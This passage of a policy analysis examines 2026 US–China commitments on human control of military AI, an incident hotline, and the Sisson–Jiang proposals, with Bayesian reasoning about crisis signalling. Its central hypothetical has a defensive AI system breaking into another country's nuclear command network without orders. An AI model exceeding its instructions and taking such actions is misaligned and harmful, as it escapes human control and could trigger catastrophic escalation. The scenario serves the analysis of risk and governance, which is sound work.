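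It is also unclear whether the dialogue held the November session that both governments had announced. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting he said the leaders had held "a robust discussion on trade policy, AI", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). So the leaders discussed AI in November, but officials may not have held a working session on it.

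### The declaration with Putin

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has a preamble and four paragraphs, on reform of the United Nations, supplies of petroleum products, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. In the paragraph on nuclear war, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

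They gave no date for this dialogue. Trump had pressed for three-way arms control talks in September, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026), but China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Bessent reported "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

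The five nuclear-weapon states had gone further in January 2022, when they said that each intended to maintain and strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, according to the Russian text that TASS published. They did not mention AI either, but a faulty warning program could lead to unintended use, so the older statement is more relevant to AI than the new one.

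| Date | Parties | What they agreed | Public record | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of the meeting | A spy, a defector or a leak |
| September 2026 | United States, China | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Written accounts from both governments | A missed meeting or an unanswered call |
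| September 2026 | US and Chinese armed forces | To sign a memorandum on crisis communication | Chinese accounts | The memorandum stays unsigned |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview | A leak, or an investigation after an attack |
| November 2026 | United States, China, Russia | A dialogue on nuclear risks | Joint declaration | Hard to establish, because the leaders set no date |

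None of these is legally binding.

### Minutes to judge an intrusion

Suppose an American AI system that defends military networks traces an intruder through a chain of computers and, without orders, breaks into a network that carries commands to Chinese missile units. Messages on that network begin to fail, and Chinese officers cannot tell whether the cause is a technical fault, spying, or the start of an attack meant to stop China from retaliating. If they suspect an attack, they have a reason to send launch orders while they still can.

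A hotline would help only if five things happened in time:

1. American staff notice what their system has done and stop it.
2. Someone with enough authority agrees to tell China.
3. A Chinese official answers the call.
4. The official gets the message to the leadership before it acts.
5. The leadership believes the message.

The hotline depends on people to use it, and China has a poor record of answering calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their US counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". The first two steps could also fail on the American side, where an agency might spend hours finding out whether the program was its own.

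Even a prompt message may not persuade anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Chinese leaders begin by thinking it equally likely that Washington did or did not order the intrusion. If it was an accident, they expect the Americans to call and explain this in time in 60% of cases. If Washington ordered it, they expect the same call in 50% of cases, because an attacker has good reason to lie. Once the call comes, the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion is:

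0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45

So the call lowers their suspicion only from 50% to 45%. Now suppose the Americans also give China the technical details it needs to shut the program out. They might manage this in 40% of accidents. An attacker might do it in only 10% of cases, since it would spoil the attack:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

A drop to 20% might persuade the leaders to wait. But those details could expose how American cyber operations work, so officials might hesitate to share them within minutes.

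The Chinese leaders might also become more suspicious if the phone did not ring. With the first set of figures, their estimate of the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion would rise from 50% to about 56%. A hotline that people expect to work could therefore make an accident look slightly more like an attack if nobody uses it.

This problem would be smaller if the caller could say something useful before knowing all the facts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed letting a government use a military hotline to report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last of these is the easiest to report quickly, but also the easiest for an attacker to fake.

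The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Conditions were easier then because those wars lasted days or weeks, so leaders had time to wait for an answer and check it against other information.

### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

Jiang made his proposals with Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Brookings published them as *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit. Jiang and Sisson belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

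Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

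In the example, a military that followed both rules would have designed its defensive software to stop before entering another country's network. But as The Straits Times describes them, neither rule forbids a human from ordering the same attack. If China became more confident that American AI never enters nuclear networks by itself, it would therefore be more likely to conclude that an intrusion was deliberate. A ban on all cyberattacks against NC3, including those ordered by humans, would avoid this. It would be harder to negotiate, though, because a military may want to keep the option of attacking, and spying on a network can look much like preparing to attack it.

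Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. At present, both could claim to keep humans in control even if one required an officer to approve each target and the other had an officer approve only the mission and let software choose the targets.

Agreement on a definition may take time. In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, American and Chinese experts drew up parallel lists of AI terms so that each side could understand precisely what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. That understanding is useful, but the two sides could still disagree on definitions. Russia has used the lack of agreed terms as a reason to oppose commitments, while Jiang treats it as a problem for the US and Chinese governments to work on.

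Neither government could check that the other followed a definition of human control, but a definition would make a breach easier to recognise if evidence of one emerged. If the definition required officers to have evidence independent of the program, investigators of a mistaken strike could ask whether an officer had seen any. Under Bessent's wording, they could ask only whether someone had been "involved".

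Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Confidence-building or arms control?

The essay in War on the Rocks, written before the Shenzhen meeting, classifies the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. The essay argues for accepting such measures because few alternatives are available. It says there is little appetite for new arms control after New START, cheating would be hard to detect, and neither side wants to disclose its capabilities or limit a technology whose military value is still uncertain.

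Governments can also expand confidence-building measures over time. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up centres to exchange information on nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended these to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the US election. The essay also suggests that when one government departs from agreed behaviour, the other may take it as an early warning.

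Talks and voluntary measures also have familiar weaknesses. Talks can become an end in themselves, and governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

This classification fits a hotline better than a promise of human control, because a hotline doesn't change either side's weapons or procedures. A rule that humans must be involved in military decisions would restrict how commanders could use AI, as an arms control agreement might, though without a text or inspections. Judging the November agreement only as a way to improve communication would overlook this restriction, which is its most ambitious part and the hardest to check.

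Perry World House is more optimistic than the essay about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It accepts that rapid technical change is an obstacle but considers the problem overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement made now could remain relevant for years. It also argues that AI's commercial origins help, since some testing standards are already public and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programs. These arguments partly answer the American objection that a treaty would soon be out of date, but they do not explain how anyone would verify that a command centre was using such standards.

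### China's position on military AI

China has warned about military AI since at least 2021, when it published a position paper that listed strategic miscalculation, loss of trust, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance among the possible results. In June 2026 Shen Jian, its ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles both military AI and nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for military AI.

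These warnings amount to an official Chinese endorsement of premise N2, that AI shortens decisions in a crisis or adds errors to them. They show what China is prepared to say, but China continues to pursue the technology. In September 2026 its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does.

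That ambition conflicts with human control in practice, even if no Chinese official ever gives a machine the final say. Liao fears that commanders under pressure will rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The War on the Rocks essay mentions one possible case, a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, but gives too little detail to show how close the two countries came or what stopped them.

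### Why both governments are cautious

Each government suspects the other of using safety to slow it down. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. They expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever the talks produced. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China's official view is that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

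After the September summit, Trump made the opposite accusation, telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." That position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The two countries could compare general testing procedures without revealing much, but a useful warning about a dangerous flaw might require describing the model that has it.

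Bessent argued that competition need not prevent an agreement on human involvement. He has a point, because a commander who starts a war through a software error gains nothing from having the better model. But competition can also make the five minutes an officer spends checking a recommendation look like a weakness.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They could put Bessent's statement in writing there and define "involved". They could also decide who answers the incident channel at night, which would be easier to test.
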